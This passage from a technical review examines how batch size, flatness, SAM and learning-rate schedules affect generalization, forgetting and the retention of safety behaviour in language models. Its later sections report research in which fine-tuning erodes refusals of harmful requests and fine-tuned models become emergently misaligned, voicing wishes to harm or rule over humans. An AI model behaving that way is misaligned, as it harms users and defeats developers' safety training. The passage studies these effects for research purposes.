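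average-case sharpness ∝ |β₁| + |β₂| + … + |β_d|

worst-case sharpness ∝ the largest |β_i|

A rule with coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) has a sum of 1 and a maximum of 1, while one with (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has a sum of 2 and a maximum of 0.5. The first is flatter by the average-case measure, and the second is flatter by the worst-case measure. Rules like the first tend to generalize better when only a few inputs affect the target, and rules like the second tend to do so when many inputs matter about equally.

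In a test with 200 inputs, 90% of them irrelevant, the average-case measure of sharpness correlated with test loss at about 0.8 across 200 trained models. The worst-case measure could rank the models in the opposite order. Choosing the right measure required knowing that most of the inputs were irrelevant, and nobody has comparable knowledge about photographs or text.

### Flat networks that only memorize

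These results leave open whether the flattest models always generalize well, even if some sharp ones do too. Wen and colleagues found that the answer depends on the network. In their task, each input is a list of 30 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 100 examples, out of more than a billion possible inputs, and measured sharpness by tr(H), the total curvature.

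| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Does SAM find one that does? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| With biases | No | No |
| With biases and simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

A bias is a constant added to a hidden unit's input. This simplified form of layer normalization divides the hidden units' outputs by their overall length.

With biases, a network can memorize the training examples and still be as flat as possible. Each of the 100 examples gets its own hidden unit, which takes the dot product of the example's 30 numbers with the input's 30 numbers and subtracts 29. If the input is the unit's own example, the result is 30 − 29 = 1. Any other input differs in at least one place, so the dot product is at most 28 and the result is negative, which the rectified unit turns into zero. An outgoing weight equal to the label then gives the right answer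 for every training example. The network outputs zero for all other inputs, so it has learned nothing about the rule.

No solution with zero training loss is flatter than the memorizing network after its weights are rescaled. At zero training loss, tr(H) is twice the squared length of the gradient of the network's output, averaged over the training examples. On each example, a hidden unit with output a and outgoing weight v contributes 31v² + a² to this squared length, where 31 counts the 30 inputs and the bias. This contribution is at least 2√31 × |a × v|. The products a × v over all units must add up to the label, which is +1 or −1, so the squared length is at least 2√31, or about 11.1. The memorizing network reaches this minimum exactly if we multiply each unit's incoming weights and bias by 2.36 and divide its outgoing weight by the same number.

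A network with only four units, one for each combination of the first two numbers, reaches the same minimum sharpness and is right about every input, so sharpness can't be used to tell the two networks apart. When Wen and colleagues trained networks with biases using SAM, the solutions were much flatter than those from gradient descent with weight decay but did worse on new examples. Without biases, no unit can respond to just one of the possible inputs, and with enough training examples every flattest solution generalizes.

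In the network with layer normalization, too, some of the flattest solutions only memorize the training data, yet SAM found a solution that generalized almost perfectly. An improvement from SAM is therefore weak evidence that flatness caused it. These results come from small networks tested on new examples from the same distribution, so they disprove the general rule that flat solutions generalize but don't show how often it fails in practice.

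### Evidence for flatness-seeking training under shift

The best practical case for flatness comes from SAM. Schapiro and Zhao (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained small networks on one kind of data and tested them on another. They compared Adam with SAM and seven of its variants, including one that applies SAM's weight shift only in the normalization layers.

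| Change between training and test data | Adam | SAM | SAM in normalization layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits rotated by 60 degrees | 25.26% | 26.10% | 24.81% |
| Digits with all pixel values raised | 84.97% | 93.88% | 95.27% |
| Forest data from sites further from water | 69.75% | 72.31% | 72.53% |
| School portraits from later years | 86.43% | 87.77% | 87.73% |

SAM did better than Adam on all four tests, by 3.4 percentage points on average, though nearly two thirds of the total gain came from the digits with raised pixel values. The learning rate also differed, at 0.01 for SAM and 0.001 for Adam. That difference could account for part or all of the gain, since changing the learning rate alone moved accuracy by more than 20 points in the previous section's shortcut experiments. The variant restricted to normalization layers matched or beat full SAM on three of the four, which suggests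 that the benefit does not require flatness with respect to all the weights.

Schapiro and Zhao also derive a bound in terms of sharpness for data that change gradually. This bound is asymptotically no better than an existing one for self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions on unlabelled data. They also acknowledge a gap between SAM's theory and its results.

Flatness-seeking methods can also help language models on standard tests. *EFlat-LoRA* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combined SAM with LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights. RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, scored 1.0% higher on average with this method than with ordinary LoRA on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. The gain is small and was measured on familiar kinds of data.

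### Recent disputes about sharpness itself

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, give evidence against the view that flatter minima generalize better. They trained image classifiers with and without weight decay, data augmentation and sharpness-aware minimization, using the same starting weights and order of examples within each comparison. The regularized networks were often sharper than the unregularized ones, even by measures that rescaling does not affect, but they were also often more accurate and more robust to corrupted images. They report that this held at batch sizes of 128 and 256, a range too narrow to support conclusions about very large batches.

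Their explanation is that a more precise rule can require a sharper solution. In one experiment, they trained small networks to separate points on two concentric circles. Sharpness rose as they moved the circles closer together, although every network still classified all the test points correctly. With less space between the classes, a small change in the weights is more likely to move the boundary across a point.

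Weight size could be a simpler explanation for part of the difference between the image classifiers. Chen and colleagues note that networks with large weights can look deceptively flat under the cross-entropy loss, as in the two-class example above. Weight decay keeps the weights small, so it can make a network look sharper without making its rule more precise.

Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) argue in *Hide & Seek* that the weak correlations instead show that adaptive sharpness is the wrong measure for transformers. A transformer's attention mechanism determines how much each part of the input affects the others. Its scores depend on two weight matrices, Q and K, only through their product QKᵀ. Multiplying Q by any invertible matrix A, and K by the transpose of A's inverse, leaves this product unchanged. Adaptive sharpness corrects for changes in the scale of individual weights but not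 for this much larger family of equivalent weights. Da Silva and colleagues propose geodesic sharpness, which treats all such equivalent weights as the same point.

Da Silva and colleagues report that their sharpness measure predicts generalization better than earlier measures. They define generalization as the gap between training and test performance. Across the measures they compared, the correlations between sharpness and this gap ranged from −0.41 to −0.71 for ImageNet models and from 0.06 to 0.38 for MNLI models. The stronger correlations suggest that poor measurement explains some of the earlier results. However, the negative correlations mean that sharper ImageNet models generalized better. A better measure may therefore make sharpness more informative even if flatter models don't generalize better, and the direction of the correlation still differs between images and text.

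### Judging large batches by their sharpness

Even if large batches find sharper solutions, none of this evidence supports concluding that large-batch models therefore do worse in new situations. A developer who found that a large-batch model was ten times as sharp as a small-batch one could not tell from this which model does better on sketches or relies less on overlapping words. Depending on the learning rate, the sharper model could do better or worse.

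The evidence also doesn't show that large batches are harmless. Andriushchenko and colleagues varied many settings across their collections of models, but they don't list batch size among them. A large-batch model could still rely more on shortcuts because it made fewer updates or trained at an unsuitable learning rate. Testing this would require tuning the learning rate at each batch size and measuring accuracy on shifted data directly. Sharpness has a clearer meaning when the weights themselves change, as they do when developers train a finished model further.

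## Flat pretraining and what survives further training

Before releasing a pretrained language model, developers usually fine-tune it on instructions, conversations or code, and often compress it to make it cheaper to run. Both steps change the weights, so if large batches do make models sharper, these steps could degrade them more.

### Longer pretraining and fragile models

Longer pretraining can improve a model but make it perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, a model with 1 billion weights, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions, with a separately tuned learning rate. Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always helped. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint with about 3 trillion tokens of pretraining scored up to 3% lower on following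 instructions than the one with 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. A 7-billion-weight model showed no such decline with up to 3 trillion tokens.

Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. With enough noise, longer pretraining at first gave better noised models and then worse ones, because the models' growing sensitivity to noise outweighed the gains from more training. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. A lower rate reduced the damage but sometimes left the model worse at the new task.

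Their theoretical explanation uses a network with two layers that only multiply by weights. Such a network learns features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength s removes an error of s². It also gives later noise something new to disturb, because each layer now multiplies the noise in the other, and this adds an error of c × s, where c depends on the amount of noise. The net effect on the noisy network's error is

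change in error = c × s − s²

If c is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 1 lowers the error by 0.5, but learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Late in pretraining, only weak features remain to be learned, so more pretraining can make the network worse once its weights move.

### Distance and curvature

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, asked whether a different way of pretraining could make models less fragile. They start from an approximation of the pretraining loss L near the pretrained weights w. If fine-tuning changes the weights by Δ, then

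L(w + Δ) ≈ L(w) + GᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

where G is the gradient and H describes the curvature of the loss. After long pretraining G is small, so the middle term nearly disappears. The curvature in the direction of fine-tuning is κ = ΔᵀHΔ/|Δ|², and substituting it gives

forgetting = L(w + Δ) − L(w) ≈ ½ × |Δ|² × κ

Forgetting is therefore about half the squared distance moved times the curvature in that direction. Suppose fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance of 0.1. In a flatter model with a curvature of 20, the pretraining loss rises by ½ × 0.01 × 20 = 0.1. In a sharper model with a curvature of 100, it rises by 0.5. To keep the rise to 0.1, the sharper model could move only 0.045, which may be too little to learn the new task.

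Dinh and colleagues' objection to sharpness measures is weaker here. Their rescaled networks compute the same function before fine-tuning, but the same weight change can affect them very differently, as in the two-weight example.

### How SAM finds flatter solutions

Developers don't know during pretraining which direction fine-tuning will take, so Watts and colleagues tried to reduce curvature in general. Their main tool was sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), the method from the previous section. Its two-step update can be written as follows:

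1. Compute the batch gradient g and move the weights uphill by a fixed distance ρ, to w′ = w + ρ × g/|g|.
2. Compute the gradient g′ at w′, go back to w, and use g′ for the update: w_new = w − η × g′.

This favours flat regions because the gradient changes along the uphill step. At w′ it is approximately

g′ ≈ g + ρ × Hg/|g|

where H is now the curvature of the batch's loss. The vector Hg/|g| is the gradient of |g|, the length of the batch gradient. SAM therefore behaves roughly as if the loss contained an extra penalty, ρ|g|. Ordinary batch training has a similar implicit penalty, proportional to |g|², whose strength depends on the learning rate. With SAM, the developer sets the strength directly through ρ.

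In the two-weight network, SAM's penalty for an example whose target is off by e is about 1.4 × ρ|e| at the flat point (1, 1) and 10 × ρ|e| at the sharp point (10, 0.1), so SAM pushes the weights towards the flat point. SAM computes two gradients for each update, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

### Less forgetting at the same fine-tuning loss

Watts and colleagues pretrained models of 20, 60 and 150 million weights on 4 to 192 billion tokens of web text. They compared SAM with AdamW, a version of Adam with modified weight decay, and also used AdamW for SAM's second step. They tuned the learning rate only for AdamW, which, if anything, put SAM at a disadvantage.

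They then fine-tuned the models on five datasets, covering code, music, instructions and two kinds of mathematics. They measured forgetting by the rise in pretraining loss. A model can always forget less by learning less, so they tried many fine-tuning learning rates and compared models that had reached the same loss on the new data.

The largest improvement came in models with 60 million weights that had trained on 192 billion tokens. Fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 for the AdamW model but only 0.1 for the SAM model, which is 80% less forgetting. SAM helped least on the instruction data, perhaps because that data most resembles the pretraining text. SAM's advantage on code grew with the amount of pretraining, as one would expect if it counteracts the fragility that Springer and colleagues found.

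SAM models had similar or slightly higher pretraining loss than AdamW models before fine-tuning. They might therefore forget less only because SAM learns more slowly, leaving them similar to AdamW models whose training stopped before they became fragile. Watts and colleagues tested this by comparing models with equal pretraining loss, and the SAM models still forgot less. On three of the datasets, AdamW models began to forget more once their pretraining loss had fallen to about 3.43, but SAM models did not.

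To test SAM on a larger model, they took OLMo-2-1B, which had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, and mid-trained it on another 50 billion with either AdamW or SAM. This time they measured forgetting by the drop in the average score on ten standard tests. Before any further change, the AdamW model averaged 43.2 and the SAM model averaged 42.9.

| Later change to the model | Reduction in forgetting with SAM |
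|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on Tülu-3 (instructions) | 35% |
| Fine-tuning on MusicPile (music) | None |
| 4-bit quantization | 40% |

Quantization compresses a model by rounding its weights, in this case to four bits each. It lowered the average score to 38.9 for the AdamW model and 40.6 for the SAM model. About four fifths of the difference between the two models' drops came from one school mathematics test, on which the AdamW model fell from 44.0 to 21.6 and the SAM model from 42.5 to 35.2. Across the other nine tests, the SAM model's drop was only about 17% smaller. The 40% figure therefore mostly reflects one ability that was especially sensitive to quantization.

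### Higher learning rates and shorter annealing

Changing the learning rate had similar effects without SAM's extra computation. Among 60-million-weight models trained on 192 billion tokens, a peak learning rate of 0.0003 gave the lowest pretraining loss. Higher rates, up to 0.003, gave a better tradeoff between learning the new data and forgetting the old.

The same was true of annealing, the period at the end of training when the learning rate falls. Annealing over the last 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but annealing over the last 5%, the shortest period Watts and colleagues tried, led to the least forgetting for a given amount of learning. The end of training seems to matter most, and using SAM only during annealing kept much of its benefit with about 10% more computation.

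Annealing may also explain part of the fragility that Springer and colleagues found. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) estimates sharpness at different points in the pretraining of five language models. Two of these models trained at a constant learning rate until a final annealing phase, and their sharpness stayed level until the rate fell, then rose steeply. In one of them, SmolLM3, forgetting also jumped at that point. Rofin and colleagues attribute overtraining to the falling learning rate rather than to the number of tokens alone, but acknowledge that their evidence does not prove causation.

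Springer and colleagues' small models complicate this explanation. All ended at a learning rate of zero, yet those trained for longer were more fragile. However, longer runs on the same schedule also make more updates at low learning rates, so these results don't separate the effect of those updates from the effect of longer training.

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights without any annealing. These models' pretraining losses were 0.071 and 0.127 higher than those of the best annealed models, but after fine-tuning their average scores were 0.3 and 1.1 points higher. The models trained without annealing were also in flatter regions of the loss. Although the gain for the smaller model is slight, both results show that choosing a pretraining method by its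 pretraining loss can lead to a worse final model.

The fine-tuning method also matters. Rofin and colleagues found that lower fine-tuning learning rates caused less forgetting, even when models reached the same training loss on the new data. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports less damage from long pretraining when developers switch gradually from pretraining to fine-tuning or keep mixing in pretraining text. A developer could offset some of a sharp model's fragility this way without pretraining it again.

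### How well curvature accounts for forgetting

Watts and colleagues tested whether their models behaved as the formula predicts. SAM and higher learning rates both lowered the curvature in the direction of fine-tuning, and longer pretraining raised it. Springer and colleagues had found that the distance moved in fine-tuning was roughly proportional to the learning rate and hardly depended on the length of pretraining, so curvature explains better than distance why models grow more fragile with longer pretraining.

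The formula predicts the amount of forgetting less reliably. Watts and colleagues found that it usually predicted more forgetting than occurred, especially at high fine-tuning learning rates and after long pretraining. Springer and colleagues found instead that large changes to the weights raised the loss well above the prediction. The two teams used different models and fine-tuning data, so both results may be correct. Once the weights have moved far, a model with five times the curvature will not necessarily forget five times as much.

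### What the results imply for batch size

Neither Watts and colleagues nor Springer and colleagues compared pretraining batch sizes. Both used batches of 256 sequences in all their small-scale pretraining runs, and Watts and colleagues used 1,024 for both versions of OLMo-2-1B. They tried fine-tuning batches of 32, 64 and 128, but only to choose a good setting. The claim that large-batch pretraining makes models forget more is therefore an inference. It assumes that large batches produce sharper models, which depends on the learning rate.

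Suppose first that the learning rate stays the same. In the edge-of-stability experiments described earlier, training on the whole dataset at every update gave curvatures about 9% and 54% higher than training with batches of 50. If the curvature in the direction of fine-tuning rose by the same proportions, the formula would predict proportional increases in forgetting for the same distance. Those increases would matter, but they are small next to the fivefold difference between AdamW and SAM. The experiments also used small networks rather than language models.

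However, developers usually raise the learning rate along with the batch size, and higher learning rates led to less forgetting. But Watts and colleagues raised the learning rate at a fixed batch size, which also increased the noise in the updates. The benefit could have come from the larger steps, which limit how sharp a solution can be, or from the added noise. If the larger steps were the cause, a large batch with a high learning rate could produce a model that forgets less, but if the noise was the cause, the larger batch would cancel some or all of the benefit.

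An experiment could separate these explanations by replacing annealing with a growing batch. Lowering the learning rate reduces both the noise and the size of the steps, while enlarging the batch at a constant learning rate mainly reduces the noise. If models trained with a growing batch became as fragile as annealed ones, the reduced noise would be the likely cause. The OLMo 1B models that Merrill and colleagues trained with different batch-size schedules could be used for a first test, since fine-tuning them takes far less compute than pretraining new ones.

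Large-batch models might even be less fragile because they receive fewer updates. On the same data, a model trained far above the critical batch size learns less, and Springer and colleagues found that models with less training are less fragile. A fair comparison would therefore match pretraining loss, as Watts and colleagues did for SAM. Batch size may also change which curvature SAM reduces. Watts and colleagues cite theory that SAM reduces the total curvature when each batch contains one example, but the largest curvature when the batch is the whole dataset.

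Direct evidence on how batch size affects forgetting is mixed and comes from different settings. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) reports that larger batches reduced forgetting in a small network learning a wave-shaped curve from 40 data points, with little further benefit beyond batches of 10. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) found that networks learning several tasks in a row were more stable with dropout, a high but falling learning rate and a shrinking batch. It recommends using these settings together, so the benefit can't be credited to batch size alone. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that, below the learning rate at which severe forgetting began, language models fine-tuned with smaller batches generally learned the new task at least as well as those fine-tuned with larger ones and did not seem to forget more.

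### Retained abilities and retained dispositions

Watts and colleagues measured retained ability, using the loss on web text and scores on standard tests, but not dispositions such as honesty or refusing harmful requests. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can also degrade safety and alignment behaviour, so flatness might help protect it. But the formula uses the curvature of the average loss on pretraining text, and that loss hardly depends on how a model responds to rare requests. A model could be flat by this measure and still lose a disposition after a small change to its weights.

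Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests after pretraining, so flat pretraining does not directly protect this behaviour. Whether refusals survive another round of fine-tuning depends on how sensitive they are to changes in the weights the model has after refusal training.

Resistance to change would also preserve bad dispositions. Pretraining text can teach a model to repeat stereotypes or to agree with whatever a user believes, and developers rely on later training to correct these habits. SAM models learned the new data about as well as AdamW models did, so flatness need not prevent fine-tuning from correcting a habit that its examples address directly. But SAM models changed less in areas the new data didn't cover. If a developer's examples correct stereotypes about women but include none about older people, stereotypes about older people may be more likely to survive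 in the flatter model.

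## Batch size and the loss of safety behaviour in fine-tuning

When customers fine-tune a chat model on their own data, it can stop refusing some harmful requests even if the new data contain nothing harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured this loss at several batch sizes in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. Few other experiments vary batch size and measure a disposition directly.

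### Harmless data and harmful answers

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, a chat model with 7 billion weights that Meta released in 2023. They trained it on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers, after removing 1,902 safety-related examples, which left about 50,000. Every run used the AdamW optimizer and made one pass through the data.

They then gave each model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories, such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5. Before fine-tuning, it was 0.3%, or one answer in 330.

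| Batch size | Updates (approximate) | Learning rate 0.00002 | Learning rate 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,130 | 23.6% | 46.4% |
| 32 | 1,570 | 20.6% | 37.9% |
| 64 | 780 | 15.8% | 31.5% |
| 128 | 390 | 16.1% | 34.2% |

Harmful answers became less common as batch size increased from 16 to 64, but not from 64 to 128. Qi and colleagues suggest that small batches and high learning rates may cause large, unstable updates that move the model further from its safety training.

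The learning rate mattered more than the batch size. Raising the learning rate 2.5-fold roughly doubled the share of harmful answers at every batch size. Cutting the batch size from 128 to 16 raised that share by only 47% at the lower learning rate and 36% at the higher one.

### The comparison with an adjusted learning rate

A run with batches of 128 makes an eighth as many updates as a run with batches of 16. At the same learning rate, the large-batch model may keep more of its refusal behaviour because training changes it less. It may also learn less from Alpaca, but the comparison of batch sizes does not measure this.

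A developer who followed the square-root rule would also multiply the learning rate by √8, or about 2.8, raising it from 0.00002 to 0.000057. The nearest run in the table, which used batches of 128 at 0.00005, did worse than the run with batches of 16 at 0.00002: 34.2% of its answers were highly harmful, compared with 23.6%. Interpolating between the two learning rates suggests that raising the rate to about 1.6 times its original value would be enough to cancel the larger batch's advantage.

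This reversal is surprising even under the square-root rule. The learning rate of 0.00005 is slightly below the one the rule prescribes, so the average movement of the weights and their random scatter should both have been slightly smaller in the large-batch run. Perhaps the size of individual steps matters, for instance if a few large steps early in training are enough to disrupt refusals. The rule also assumes that noise dominates the gradient, which may not have been true at these batch sizes.

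The number of updates does not explain the results by itself either. Qi and colleagues also trained for five passes with batches of 128 at the lower learning rate, which takes about 1,960 updates. The share of harmful answers was 13.0%, compared with 20.6% after one pass with batches of 32, which takes fewer updates (1,570). They suspect that overfitting made the model worse at answering harmful requests too. Training on repeated examples also differs from training on new ones, because the gradient shrinks as the model fits the repeated examples.

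At a fixed learning rate, larger batches preserved more refusals in this model, at least up to a batch size of 64. The experiment gives no reason to expect the same benefit when the learning rate rises with the batch size. It is also only weak evidence that large batches do harm in that case, because the reversal appeared in one pair of runs, and the two models may have learned different amounts.

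Chance could account for part of these differences. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated each fine-tuning run five times with different random seeds. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with 1 billion weights complied with between 73% and 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed. A range of 9 points over five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard error of about 5.5 points, not much less than the 7.5-point difference between batch sizes of 16 and 128 at the lower learning rate.

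Qi and colleagues' results probably varied less because their models always gave the most likely answer, while Fraser and colleagues sampled answers at random in this test. The whole pattern is also less likely to be due to chance because the decline was similar at both learning rates.

### Batch sizes with more training or a lower learning rate

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, dealt with part of the confound by training for more passes over the data when a setting slowed learning. They fine-tuned the same Llama model on Dolly, another collection of harmless instructions, with batches of 16, 64 and 256. They report that larger batches preserved more refusals at similar usefulness, measured with a standard instruction-following test.

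They found the same with gradient accumulation, which combines the gradients of several batches before each update. This amounts to using a larger batch, so it is a second test of batch size.

The extra passes made up for only some of the missing updates. Dolly has about 14,400 examples, so five passes with batches of 256 take about 280 updates, while a single pass with batches of 16 takes 900. Kim and colleagues also varied batch size and learning rate separately, so they did not test raising both together.

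With the best combination of settings, the share of harmful answers fell from 16.0% to 4.6%, while usefulness rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. These gains can't all be attributed to batch size, since the search also covered the learning rate and the number of passes. However, the tuned model's score on complex but harmless prompts fell from 80.5% to 74.8%.

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* favours small batches instead, combined with low learning rates. Its tests of retained abilities included refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. For a model with 7 billion weights, the paper describes starting with batches of 16, finding a learning rate that causes little forgetting, and then trying a larger batch. The larger batch did not improve the balance between learning and retention on any of the three new tasks. However,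 that balance was calculated from an average over nine kinds of ability, which could have hidden a change in refusals alone.

The two recommendations are compatible if the learning rates in the Llama experiments were too high for small batches. In that case, either a larger batch or a lower learning rate would reduce the damage. *Tune for Retention* notes that larger batches can stabilize training at high learning rates.

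Kim and colleagues also tested how easily refusals break by adding random noise to the chat model's weights. Refusals disappeared at a noise level that reduced usefulness only slightly. A model can therefore look robust on ordinary tasks while its refusals are fragile.

One study found more harmful answers in models whose weights had moved further during fine-tuning. But *Tune for Retention* reports that the distance moved did not distinguish runs with catastrophic forgetting from those without it. Distance is likely to be an unreliable guide if direction also matters, as it does in the quadratic account of forgetting.

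### Training on the model's own answers

Fraser and colleagues tested whether the training process or the content of the data causes the loss of refusals. They kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones written by the Llama model they were about to fine-tune. The batch size of 64, the learning rate and the number of examples stayed the same.

The model lost far less of its safety when trained on its own answers than when trained on the original answers. Compared with before training, it complied with fewer harmful requests after one pass over the Dolly questions, but was slightly less safe after five.

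This comparison says something about gradient noise. If a model draws each answer y from its own probabilities p(y), the average gradient of its loss, −ln p(y), is (writing ∇ for the gradient)

−(sum over y of p(y) × ∇p(y)/p(y)) = −∇(sum over y of p(y)) = −∇(1) = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the average push on the weights is zero and, as in the coin-toss example, only noise remains at first. This noise did so little damage that most of the harm in ordinary fine-tuning seems to come from the consistent push of new data. Batch size does not change the average of that push, but it does change how many updates apply it.

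The argument holds only approximately for the actual experiment, because the average gradient is exactly zero only before the first update, and only if the answers are unaltered samples from the model. Five passes over the same answers also allow some memorization. The model assigns lower probability to answers from another source, so they probably produce more noise as well as a consistent average gradient. Repeating the experiment at several batch sizes would show how much the noise contributes.

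The choice of dataset can also matter more than any change in batch size. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on 15,000 examples from ORCA, a third instruction dataset, none of its answers to the test requests counted as harmful. With default settings, 16.0% of answers counted as harmful after fine-tuning on Dolly and 18.5% after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats the loss of refusals as ordinary forgetting and applies methods designed to prevent forgetting. The most successful method stores harmful requests with the original model's output scores, and penalizes the model being fine-tuned for departing from those scores. It reduced harmful answers while preserving performance on the new task. This supports the view that refusals fade because nothing in the new data maintains them.

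*Retaining by Doing* (2025) argues more generally that models forget less when they train on their own outputs, as they do in reinforcement learning. *Tune for Retention* disputes that this is necessary. In one case where ordinary fine-tuning had caused severe forgetting, a lower learning rate and a smaller batch preserved 9.3 percentage points more of the earlier abilities and lowered performance on the new task by only 1.0 point. Both papers can be right about part of the effect, since self-generated data reduce the pressure on the weights to change, and a lower learning rate and smaller batch limit how far the weights move in response.

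### Emergent misalignment and the length of training

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour well beyond the subject of the training data. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example starts to behave in broadly harmful or deceptive ways. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model's answers to unrelated questions then expressed a wish to harm or rule over humans.

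Losing refusals is a separate change from emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the GPT-4o experiment and found that the model trained on insecure code still refused 98.1% of harmful requests, compared with 99.0% for a version trained on secure code. Batch size could therefore affect refusals without affecting emergent misalignment.

Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, mostly with two random seeds each. They counted a model as emergently misaligned if it gave significantly worse answers after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. This comparison controls for the damage that any fine-tuning on code might do. Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, met the criterion with both seeds, and three more met it with one.

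Each run made a single pass over 5,400 examples in batches of 128, which takes 43 updates. Schreiber and Goldstein saved versions of each model during training and looked for the last one without significant misalignment. Across the seven misaligned runs, these versions had learned 93% of the task on average, as measured by how much insecure code they wrote. In five of the seven, stopping early avoided misalignment and kept at least 90% of task performance.

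Early stopping has limits. A model may have changed even when tests find no significant difference, and the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one on prompts designed to provoke misalignment. Early stopping also failed for all 12 models trained on reckless medical advice. They became misaligned after learning 39% of the task on average, and none could keep 90% of task performance without misalignment. Bad medical advice is much closer than insecure code to the test questions about harm and safety, which may be why early stopping could not separate learning the task from becoming misaligned.

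Schreiber and Goldstein did not vary the batch size, but their update counts show how it could matter. In both DeepSeek-V3.1 runs, the last version without significant misalignment came at update 8. With batches of 1,024, the whole pass through the training data would take six updates. A large-batch run at the same learning rate might therefore end before misalignment appears, and perhaps before the model learns the task. With batches of 16, the pass would take about 340 updates, leaving much more time for overtraining.

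The number of updates is again only a rough measure of how far training has gone. OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not provide intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment while keeping 97.7% of task performance.

Training loss may be a better measure. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment mostly increased as the loss on the narrow training data fell. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules, including some in which the rate repeatedly rose and fell. No schedule produced a clearly better-aligned model at a similar or lower loss. If the same holds for batch size, models trained with small and large batches should be equally misaligned once they fit the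 bad examples equally well.

Other evidence suggests that loss is not the only factor. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Jason, working with Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney, reports that the choice of optimizer strongly affects emergent misalignment. Optimizers that concentrated weight changes in fewer directions caused more misalignment. A developer who changes the optimizer to suit a much larger batch could therefore also change how misaligned the model becomes. Jason also reports that model size hardly matters, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion weights.

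*BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a constraint on a model's internal features that prevented emergent misalignment during one pass through the training data. With further passes, misalignment returned despite the constraint.

### Doubts about measuring emergent misalignment

Some of the apparent effects may come from superficial properties of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage made the model misaligned, as in earlier work. About 40 examples of sound advice then seemed to reverse this, and the model stayed aligned when training on risky advice resumed.

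Rao and colleagues then noticed that the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and risky advice could misalign the model again. Their earlier results apparently reflected both the length of the answers and the quality of the advice.

Rao and colleagues also looked for an internal sign of misalignment. Earlier work had reported that the direction of the weight changes turned suddenly when misalignment began. They saw occasional turns, but these did not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour. They tested only one model. They conclude that existing demonstrations may overstate how robust the effect is, but they do not deny that it exists.

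The measured rate of misalignment also depends on the choice of test questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the 20% rate of misaligned answers in GPT-4o, the best-known figure, came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected after seeing interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein used 240 prompts, but their two automated judges agreed only moderately on the scores.

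Answer length could also distort a comparison of batch sizes. Developers usually count a fine-tuning batch in examples, so doubling the length of the answers doubles the number of answer tokens used for each update. Two runs with the same number of examples per batch can therefore differ in gradient noise, and an experimenter who compared datasets or batch sizes without matching answer lengths could confuse the effect of length with that of the dataset or batch size.

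## Reinforcement learning with large batches and imperfect rewards

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own training answers, whereas in supervised fine-tuning the answers exist before training starts. Batch size in RL therefore also sets how many answers the model writes before its weights change. A grader scores these answers, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely, including any that the grader scored too high by mistake.

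### How GRPO learns from a batch of answers

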